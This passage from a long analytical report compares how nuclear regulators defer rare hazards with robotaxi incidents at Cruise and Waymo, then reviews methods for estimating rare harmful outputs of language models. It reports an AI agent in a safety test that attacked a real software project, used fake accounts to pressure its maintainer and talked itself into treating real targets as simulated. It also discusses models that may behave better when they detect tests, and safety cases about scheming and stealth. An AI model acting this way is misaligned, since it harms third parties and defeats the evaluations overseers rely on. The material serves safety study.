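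The NRC can fairly reply that most of the new hazards turned out to be manageable, so recalculating them every ten years would have produced a lot of paperwork and few repairs. But nobody could know which hazards were manageable before doing the calculations, and a plant with a serious weakness would have waited as long as the others for its recalculation.

### How the arrangements compare

Judged by the four-part test for a temporary deferral, the three arrangements are strong in different places.

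| | US generic issues and post-Fukushima reviews | UK assessment findings | Periodic safety review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | NRC staff and each operator | The company that builds the reactor | The operator |
| Date or trigger | Dates for replies, but flexible targets for closure | A stage of construction or start-up | Usually every ten years |
| Consequence | The NRC may change or suspend a licence, within the Backfit Rule | ONR can refuse consent for the next stage | The regulator can set conditions on further operation |
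| Interim protection | Sometimes required, as with FLEX | Not needed until fuel arrives | Decided case by case |

The British findings come closest to meeting every part of the test. ONR controls something the builder wants, and no reactor accident can happen before fuel arrives. Regulators of old plants rarely have that advantage, because they have to interrupt a business that is already running.

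The ten-year review sets the firmest deadline for operating plants, but a hazard discovered in year two may wait eight years unless the regulator acts separately. The US response to Fukushima provided better interim protection because operators bought portable equipment while they were still recalculating the hazards. A regulator could combine the two approaches by demanding temporary protection as soon as a new hazard is discovered and making the next ten-year review the deadline for a permanent decision.

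### Scenarios that never reach a list

All of these records cover only problems that somebody has registered. In 1985 the NRC could count sump blockage as resolved, and its files would have supported that view for the next decade. The NRC did not count chemical reactions in the sump until researchers tested for them. A programme can therefore have a high closure rate either because its staff are good at solving problems or because they have stopped finding new ones.

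Sometimes a company knows about a scenario that its regulator does not. In 2010 the Japanese regulator's files would have shown an unfinished tsunami check at Fukushima Daiichi, but not the 15.7-metre estimate that TEPCO had held since 2008. Anyone calculating a closure rate from those files would have counted the plant the same as any other with unfinished paperwork.

Screening can also keep a scenario off the list of postponed items. An event below the credibility threshold that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would usually not be added to that list, so a later audit of open items would not find it. To find such events, an auditor would have to compare the plant's original list of possible events with the list left after screening, and check the reasons for each removal.

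## Rare events met by driverless cars in service

Driverless cars run into unusual situations far more often than nuclear reactors do. A fleet of several thousand routinely encounters dark traffic lights, flooded roads and misplaced cones, and bystanders film what happens. Among AI systems, driverless cars have the most public field experience under written safety cases. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described the method behind its safety case in 2023 but has not published the whole argument.

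### How the standards draw the boundary

The outermost boundary is the operational design domain. A company might limit its cars to mapped city streets, at up to 45 mph, in any weather short of snow. Inside that domain the car can still meet events that nobody could expect it to handle, so engineers need a second boundary between those events and the ones it must handle.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its motorway lane, prohibits these systems from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Engineers can decide which collisions are preventable by comparing the system with a model of a careful human driver. In the model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk when another car cuts in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g.

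If the other car is 20 km/h slower, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres before the model driver matches its speed. By this standard, a collision is preventable if the car cuts in 20 metres ahead, and the system must avoid it, but a collision is not preventable if the car cuts in 5 metres ahead.

ISO 34502, a 2022 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), builds a test method on the same two conditions. Engineers use recorded traffic to establish how closely and abruptly drivers cut in, then test the system across that range. This works well for manoeuvres that appear thousands of times in the recordings, but much less well for events too rare to have been recorded.

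ISO 21448, also from 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken but the sensors or software are not good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers redesign the system to handle the known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones through simulation and road driving. They can never show that they have found them all, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the system after release.

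A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules are built around a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal as also requiring manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to monitor their cars in service. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasts this approach with requiring every car to reach a single performance figure.

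The rules take two legal forms, a UN Regulation (number 185) and a Global Technical Regulation. The US takes part only in the second scheme, whose rules have no force until the national regulator adopts its own version. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, welcomed the rules as a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology. The rules leave manufacturers to argue that they have foreseen enough, and three events in California illustrate how hard that is.

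### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman crossing against the signal stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which had no one on board.

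Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the next few seconds in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The car struck the woman at about 19 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later it started to pull over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

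Cruise had programmed its cars to either pull out of traffic or stay put after a collision, depending on the type of impact. The software misclassified this one as a side impact and directed the car to pull over, according to Cruise's recall filing with the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). The car's body largely hid the woman from its laser sensors, and the software had stopped tracking her as a pedestrian.

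The manoeuvre made no allowance for this kind of error. Cruise had not required the software to establish where the person was before the car moved again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the car had started a request for remote help but did not wait for an answer. The car was already moving when remote staff connected, within about five seconds of the impact. It might have continued for up to 100 feet if a spinning wheel had not triggered a fault response.

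Cruise had foreseen that a car should sometimes stay put, but not that its software might wrongly move the car while someone was trapped underneath. Staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event.

Whether the first collision was preventable under the test in Regulation 157 is arguable. The car could have avoided the woman by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but that was only 0.78 seconds before the impact, and the regulation's model driver takes 1.15 seconds to start braking. The dragging was much more clearly preventable, since Cruise's own technical investigators accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

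The scenario looked absurdly unlikely partly because staff described the whole sequence of events, from the Nissan to the woman's path through the air. Analysts who split a flood into 200 versions make each version look rare in the same way. The hazard that mattered was more general, and the car should not move while a person may be under it, however the person got there. Koopman similarly concludes that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

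Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road while it investigated the crash, without any interim protection against a hazard that had just severely injured someone. The review took about three weeks, which the company attributed partly to the rarity of the circumstances. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused the whole driverless fleet two days later, more than three weeks after the crash. The repair was quick. By 7 November, 36 days after the crash, Cruise had developed an update that would have kept the car stationary, and it recalled 950 vehicles.

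### One power cut, many stalled cars

Koopman suspects that Cruise's cars started moving again so readily because the company had faced heavy criticism for blocking traffic. Two years later, Waymo's cars caused problems by waiting.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its software treats them as four-way stops and sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. But the requests for confirmation arrived together, and the backlog left cars standing in the road.

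The first hours of the blackout went fairly smoothly. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later told city supervisors that the difficulty came as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. City officials counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more in the company's data, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Some of the stalled cars held up fire engines and buses. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, according to an account of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

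A hypothetical fleet shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes a remote worker one minute. A team of 25 workers can handle 1,500 requests an hour, which is more than enough. In a blackout, each car sends a request after every ten minutes of driving, so demand would be 6,000 requests an hour if the cars never had to wait. The queue would grow until each car was waiting about half an hour for an answer. Every car would be working as designed, and a test of one car at one dark junction would find nothing wrong.

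Waymo had therefore foreseen the event at a single junction but had not prepared adequately for its effect on the whole fleet. The confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* notes that city officials had already documented dozens of unexpected stops by driverless cars before California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the failure was in operations management rather than software.

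Waymo announced a fleet-wide software update three days after the power cut (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). More capable software should reduce the number of requests to staff, but only another large blackout, or a realistic simulation of one, can show whether the remaining requests would still overwhelm them.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

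Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. These situations led California to bar the cars a year later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
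| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars pass ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | It installs new software on the affected cars, and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of Route 101 |
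| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall for closed lanes, with no remedy ready |

The events up to June come from the company's first recall filing on the problem, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covered 3,871 cars. Waymo attributed the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

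Waymo had installed a remedy on every affected car six weeks after the May events, and it had restricted freeway driving in the meantime. This was much better than Cruise's response, but the remedy did not solve the problem. Eleven cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and late November, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). The last three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo narrowed its operational design domain to keep cars away from closures.

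That failure exposes a weakness in using the domain as a safeguard. A company can easily keep its cars off freeways because their locations are fixed. Keeping cars out of closed lanes is harder, since crews move cones overnight and maps go out of date. The car has to detect a closure to stay out of it, and the software had failed to do that.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and banned them until the company demonstrates effective corrective action (The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in other states too, but continued to serve ordinary streets. It had reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

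Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished its update for that problem on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reported that its remedy was still in development. There was still no fix for the closed-lane problem at the end of the month, when Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

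The recall has no fix, but this deferral has a responsible company, a trigger, a regulator withholding permission and strong interim protection. The public was less well protected between late June and early November, when the cars were back on freeways with a remedy that Waymo considered sufficient.

Other Waymo recalls also show that installing a fix may not remove the hazard. The company recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had driven past stopped school buses. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. In April 2026 a car entered a flooded road, and Waymo changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Yet in May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, as CBS News' *California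 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and the company claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes (Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). An independent analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

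For common crashes, 270 million miles is a lot of evidence. Suppose human drivers on the same roads would have 4 injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 in total. A reduction of 82% would leave about 194. Chance alone would typically move a count of that size up or down by about 14, and seldom by more than 28, so the true reduction would probably lie between 79% and 85%. Chance can't explain a difference this large, though critics can still question whether the human drivers are a fair comparison.

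Now take a type of accident that has never happened. If its probability is p per mile, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without one is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

We can take the highest plausible rate to be the one that would produce such a clean record 5% of the time, since any higher rate would produce one less often.

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

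Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the rate is no higher than 3 divided by the number of event-free miles.

| Miles without the event | Highest plausible rate |
| --- | --- |
| 5 million | 1 in 1.7 million miles |
| 270 million | 1 in 90 million miles |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion miles |

A perfect record over 270 million miles would still be compatible with a rate of one such accident per 90 million miles. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week covers 90 million miles in 18 weeks, so it could have nearly three such accidents a year. Ruling out rates above 1 in a billion miles would take the same fleet more than 11 years. The company would probably replace the software many times in that period, and the older miles would then be evidence about software no longer in use.

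After the Cruise crash, the company estimated in November 2023 that, without its update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles. A record with no such crash over that distance could not have revealed the fault, yet a fleet that drove 270 million miles could expect between about 3 and 27 of them.

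The rate of events that strike a whole fleet is even harder to estimate from mileage, because miles driven on the same day are not independent. A million miles driven on a day without a blackout gives almost no evidence of how the fleet copes with one. Exposure to such events should therefore be measured in time. Five years without a fleet-wide disaster would rule out only rates above 3/5 per year, or about one every 20 months, however many cars were on the road.

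Crash statistics also omit near misses. The closed-lane events injured nobody, so they did not worsen Waymo's injury record, even though construction workers might have been standing in those lanes. The injury record is still the more useful evidence for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver, because common crashes cause most of the harm. A regulator deciding whether to allow thousands of identical cars onto freeways also has to consider failures that have not yet appeared in that record.

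### Nuclear regulators and AI components without a failure rate

A nuclear plant that installs an AI system will have no operating record comparable to 270 million miles of driving. In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They wrote that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also considered most AI systems too complex for testing alone to provide any significant assurance of safety.

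This is a serious obstacle for probabilistic risk assessment, which needs a probability at every branch of an event tree. The regulators propose relying on the design around the AI. Conventional equipment can restrict the AI's outputs to a safe range, so that even a bizarre output does no harm, or an independent system of known reliability can deal with the consequences of a failure. If the consequences would be very severe and no conventional system could prevent them, the regulators think it would be very hard to justify using AI at all.

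Engineers can apply this advice in an event tree by assuming that the AI always fails. Suppose a dangerous disturbance occurs once in 1,000 years and an AI system is supposed to respond. To keep the accident frequency at 1 in a million a year, a conventional back-up must then fail no more than 1 time in 1,000. Engineers can test whether the back-up meets this limit without knowing anything about the AI, provided the AI can't disable the back-up or cause new disturbances.

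The second condition is easy to overlook because an AI system can make an initiating event more frequent without directly controlling the reactor. In an example from the three regulators, an AI system analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts extra demands on its safety systems. The regulators also warn of common-cause failure if several reactors use the same AI.

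Their paper sets out principles and is explicitly neither a requirement nor formal guidance. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* also covers the subject, but it is a technical report, not a safety standard.

Driverless cars can adopt only part of this approach. No simple conventional system can take over the driving in a busy street, so the AI has to be reliable. Engineers can still put simple limits on particular actions. A rule that kept a car still after any collision with a possible pedestrian, until a remote worker had looked at the cameras, would probably have prevented the dragging in 2023. But remote workers are not an independent back-up when every car needs them at once, as the San Francisco blackout showed. Stopping is not always safe either, because a stationary car can trap a pedestrian or block a fire engine.

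## Experiments that estimate rare failures of AI models

Suppose a language model gives dangerous instructions in response to one query in 10 million. A developer who runs 100,000 test queries has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If people send the released model a billion queries a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. That volume is realistic. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT.

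If a developer tests 100,000 queries and sees no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 33,000. At a billion queries a day, that rate would produce about 30,000 failures a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million queries, the developer would need to test about 30 million queries and have some way of judging every answer.

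A developer who wants to defer a scenario because it is rare therefore needs stronger evidence than a test that found no failures. AI developers have an advantage over reactor operators because they can run the same system thousands of times and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. They also have to account for two kinds of rare failure. A few unusual queries might trigger the failure almost every time, or many ordinary queries might each trigger it very occasionally because a model's output is partly random.

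### Forecasting from the worst test queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of test queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. It measures each test query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a query on the first attempt but comply once in 1,000 attempts, and a pass-or-fail test would give that query the same result as one the model always refuses.

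In most of their experiments, they chose one specific harmful answer and used the model's word probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to give it. This takes little compute but misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted the harmful ones.

The extrapolation comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists also use to estimate rare floods. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then among the highest scores the relationship is roughly a straight line:

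log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to queries too rare to appear there. In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the forecast might look like this:

| Query | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| Worst in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| Worst in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
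| Worst in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

Between the two measured rows, the number of zeros falls from six to four, or to two-thirds of its value. The method assumes that it falls to two-thirds of its value again with every further tenfold increase in queries.

The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the worst query in 1,000 had a chance of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 would fall fiftyfold, to about 1 in 3,000.

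In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Low forecasts matter most for a deferral because they make a dangerous scenario look safe to postpone.

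The smaller experiment, which sampled whole answers, had a much lower average error of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. They caution that these answers may not match the model's behaviour in open-ended tasks.

The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, because the researchers had to run the larger set to check each forecast. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. The researchers expect the line to continue that far, but did not test this.

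### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Sampling 100 answers to a query cannot show whether the model would give a harmful answer once in a million attempts. Wu and Hilton (2024) formalise this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. If a behaviour is much rarer than 1 in n, n samples will almost always give an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 1 in 10 billion or 10 billion times smaller.

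"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" studies a deliberately simple version of the problem of estimating rare failures. It considers how often very small models, given random strings of text, pick a particular word fragment as the most likely to come next. The models were small enough to run on more than 4 billion samples, which gave the approximate probability.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Its method divides a rare event into more likely stages and multiplies their probabilities together. For example, a 1-in-a-million event can be divided into six stages that each have a 1-in-10 chance. At each stage, the algorithm keeps the model's internal states that came closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them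 and continues.

Older methods that search for triggering text often found none and gave estimates of zero. Another older method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method was less biased, though its errors varied more across targets. They suggest that an auditor worried about catastrophe may prefer the method that overestimates. The same reasoning applies to deferrals, because an overestimate leads to unnecessary work, while a false zero may end the investigation.

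Parulekar and Liu used models with only one to four layers, and some of the internal states the algorithm finds may not correspond to any text a person could type. They therefore treat the estimates as diagnostic evidence and not as a safety certificate.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models that people use. They sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them over 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

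Researchers used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers without generating as many answers as ordinary sampling requires. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then corrected for the alteration. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time and is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each one. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000, so the estimate for the original model is 1/2 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

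These estimates apply only to the exact wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, the probabilities often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is far too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples, but the higher one shows that the original wording was a poor guide to how the model would respond to other wordings.

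In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a method that does not need an unsafe version of the model. It starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies partial answers that seem to be heading towards the harmful behaviour and drops some of the others, then adjusts how much each answer counts so that the copying does not inflate the estimate. It first sorts the partial answers by the model's internal states, because the opening words rarely indicate how an answer will end, and later by how harmful the text has become.

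One test measured how often a small story-writing model turned a particular opening into a toxic story. The rate was 12.4 per million, based on more than a million ordinary samples. Each method was then run 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run.

| Method | Average estimate, per million | Spread between runs, per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 16.7 | 37.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, sorting by harmfulness only | 18.6 | 47.9 |
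| Liu and colleagues, sorting by internal states first | 12.5 | 20.7 |

The best average almost exactly matches the reference rate, but this is partly luck. The million ordinary samples contained only about 13 toxic stories, so the reference rate is uncertain by more than a quarter. The spread between runs is larger than the estimate, so a developer who ran the method once could get a badly wrong answer. Liu and colleagues calculated that their best versions were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling on this task, but a failure with a rate of 1 in 10 million is more than 100 times rarer than the one they measured.

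Liu and colleagues' method has a practical advantage for postponed work, because a developer who later broadens the definition of harm can reuse the old samples. In one test, methods built around the original definition underestimated the broader risk by about 60%, while the versions of their method that used internal states were within about 2%.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe the field as "still in its infancy". Its methods can already show that a failure is more common than a small test suggested, but they are less suited to showing that a failure is rare enough to ignore, because the lowest estimates are the hardest to check.

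### Replaying an attack on a real software project

Some failures involve a long series of actions rather than a single answer. On 28 July 2026, AISI staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems during a cybersecurity test, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. AI agents, models that act through software tools, had targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

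The maintainer's side rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that researchers found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the results do not give a failure rate for ordinary use.

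In October AISI published replays of the incident. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the design. Researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In other versions they edited the summary to state that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

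This information did not lower the attack rate. When researchers asked it separately, the model often agreed that an attack would be harmful, but it still attacked. In its written reasoning, it often concluded wrongly that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one, so AISI called this pattern "motivated reasoning".

Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports the results of separate replays that Anthropic ran. When the models started from the same point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%.

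The 83% is a conditional probability, like the chance that a barrier fails once a flood has reached it. To estimate the rate in real use, a developer would also need to know how often the model gets into such a situation. If one real task in 1,000 led there, the overall rate would be about 1 attack in 1,200 tasks, but if only one in 10 million did, it would be about 1 in 12 million. Replays can't measure how often the situation arises because the researchers choose the starting point.

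The replays are still useful for deferral decisions. A developer who had dismissed this scenario because it required several safeguards to fail could learn from the replays that one safeguard, the model's own restraint, provides almost no protection at that point.

### Turning test scores into risk estimates

Estimating harm requires more than an accurate failure rate. As in probabilistic risk assessment for AI, researchers also ask experts to judge the steps between a model's output and the damage.

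In a 2025 pilot study, Malcolm Murray and colleagues gave experts information from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks for AI models, and asked them to estimate probabilities for a risk scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise on biological risks the same year, with 46 experts and 22 forecasters who had strong track records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of leading virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, but fell to 0.4% if governments and developers also adopted certain safeguards.

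These numbers connect a test score to a harm, which few other studies do. But nobody can check them against a record of AI-assisted epidemics. Most participants also expected models to reach that score after 2030, but later testing found that a model had already reached it in 2025. Experts on epidemics can still misjudge how soon AI models will reach a given score.

Experts can also disagree widely. In a forecasting tournament the same institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong record gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. That question was much broader than the biological one, so the eightfold difference only roughly indicates how much experts on a specific threat model might disagree.

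The overall estimate can depend heavily on how an assessor combines the experts' answers. If nine experts put a scenario at 1 in 10,000 a year and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100, the median is 1 in 10,000 but the mean is about 1 in 900. An assessor who reports only the median ignores the expert most worried about the scenario, who may be wrong or may know something the others do not. A developer who uses such an estimate to justify deferring the scenario should publish the range of answers and the reasons behind the highest one.

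### When test results apply to real use

A forecast based on test queries depends on real queries resembling them. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that attackers may adapt. Angell and colleagues also successfully forecast the risk from unseen queries, but they randomly split a pool of reworded requests into test and unseen queries, so the unseen set probably included new wordings of requests already in the test set. Real users will also make requests that don't appear in the pool in any wording.

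The developer also has to assume that the model will stay the same. According to eWeek, a later Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with an earlier Mythos model. By contrast, AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Even an unchanged model can become more capable if users let it run for longer, as AISI found when it raised the computing limits in its tests.

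A developer can build both of these assumptions into a temporary deferral. A new version, a higher computing limit or a marked change in users' queries could each trigger a new assessment, because the developer can observe all three.

It is much harder to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 out of 10 real opportunities, but recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured failure rate would be:

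1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000

The model would look 100 times safer than it is. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Models may well have enough clues to recognise a test. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent confined to a test environment identified the institute by name, worked out who a human operator was and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research. AISI's October study found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour, better detection of tests or both.

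The Mythos 5 incident shows how difficult it is to tell whether a model believes it is in a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI was unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The model had been told that its target was real, but it may not have believed this. Researchers can also give a model false information by accident. In separate incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had been connected to the open internet after being told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

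A clean result is especially hard to interpret under these conditions. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage of research in four models. In a similar study, 300 clean runs of a model would rule out only sabotage rates above about 1 in 100, and only if the model behaved the same way outside the test. AISI considers it significantly harder to establish whether a model will misbehave than to measure what it can do.

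For scenarios in which the model acts against its developer's wishes, a deferral depends most on the assumption that the model behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test. A deferral relies on a later assessment to catch what the first one missed. If the model recognises both assessments as tests and behaves differently in them, the second will miss the same failure. For misuse by people, the greater weakness is usually the mismatch between test queries and real ones, because an attacker can keep searching for a wording that the developer never tried.

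Monitoring real use can provide some independent evidence. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among incoming queries, which could warn a developer that a failure is becoming likely. A developer can also compare an agent's behavior in ordinary work with its behavior in tests, but this may reveal a rare failure only after it has done harm. Limiting what the agent can reach, such as by blocking internet access it does not need, provides protection until a failure is detected, even if the estimated failure rate is wrong.

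## What published safety cases for frontier AI leave out

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a detailed argument that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. Outside reviewers have examined whether the evidence in each argument supported the conclusion and whether a reader could tell which scenarios the company had considered.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

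An AI model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and it is scheming if it hides this from them. A scheming model might slip flaws into code while appearing to cooperate. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that even if the model was misaligned, it lacked the abilities to cause severe harm. They did not try to show that it was aligned, which nobody yet knows how to prove.

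The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to reason about oneself and one's surroundings, such as who is watching and what can be changed, and to use that reasoning to reach a goal.

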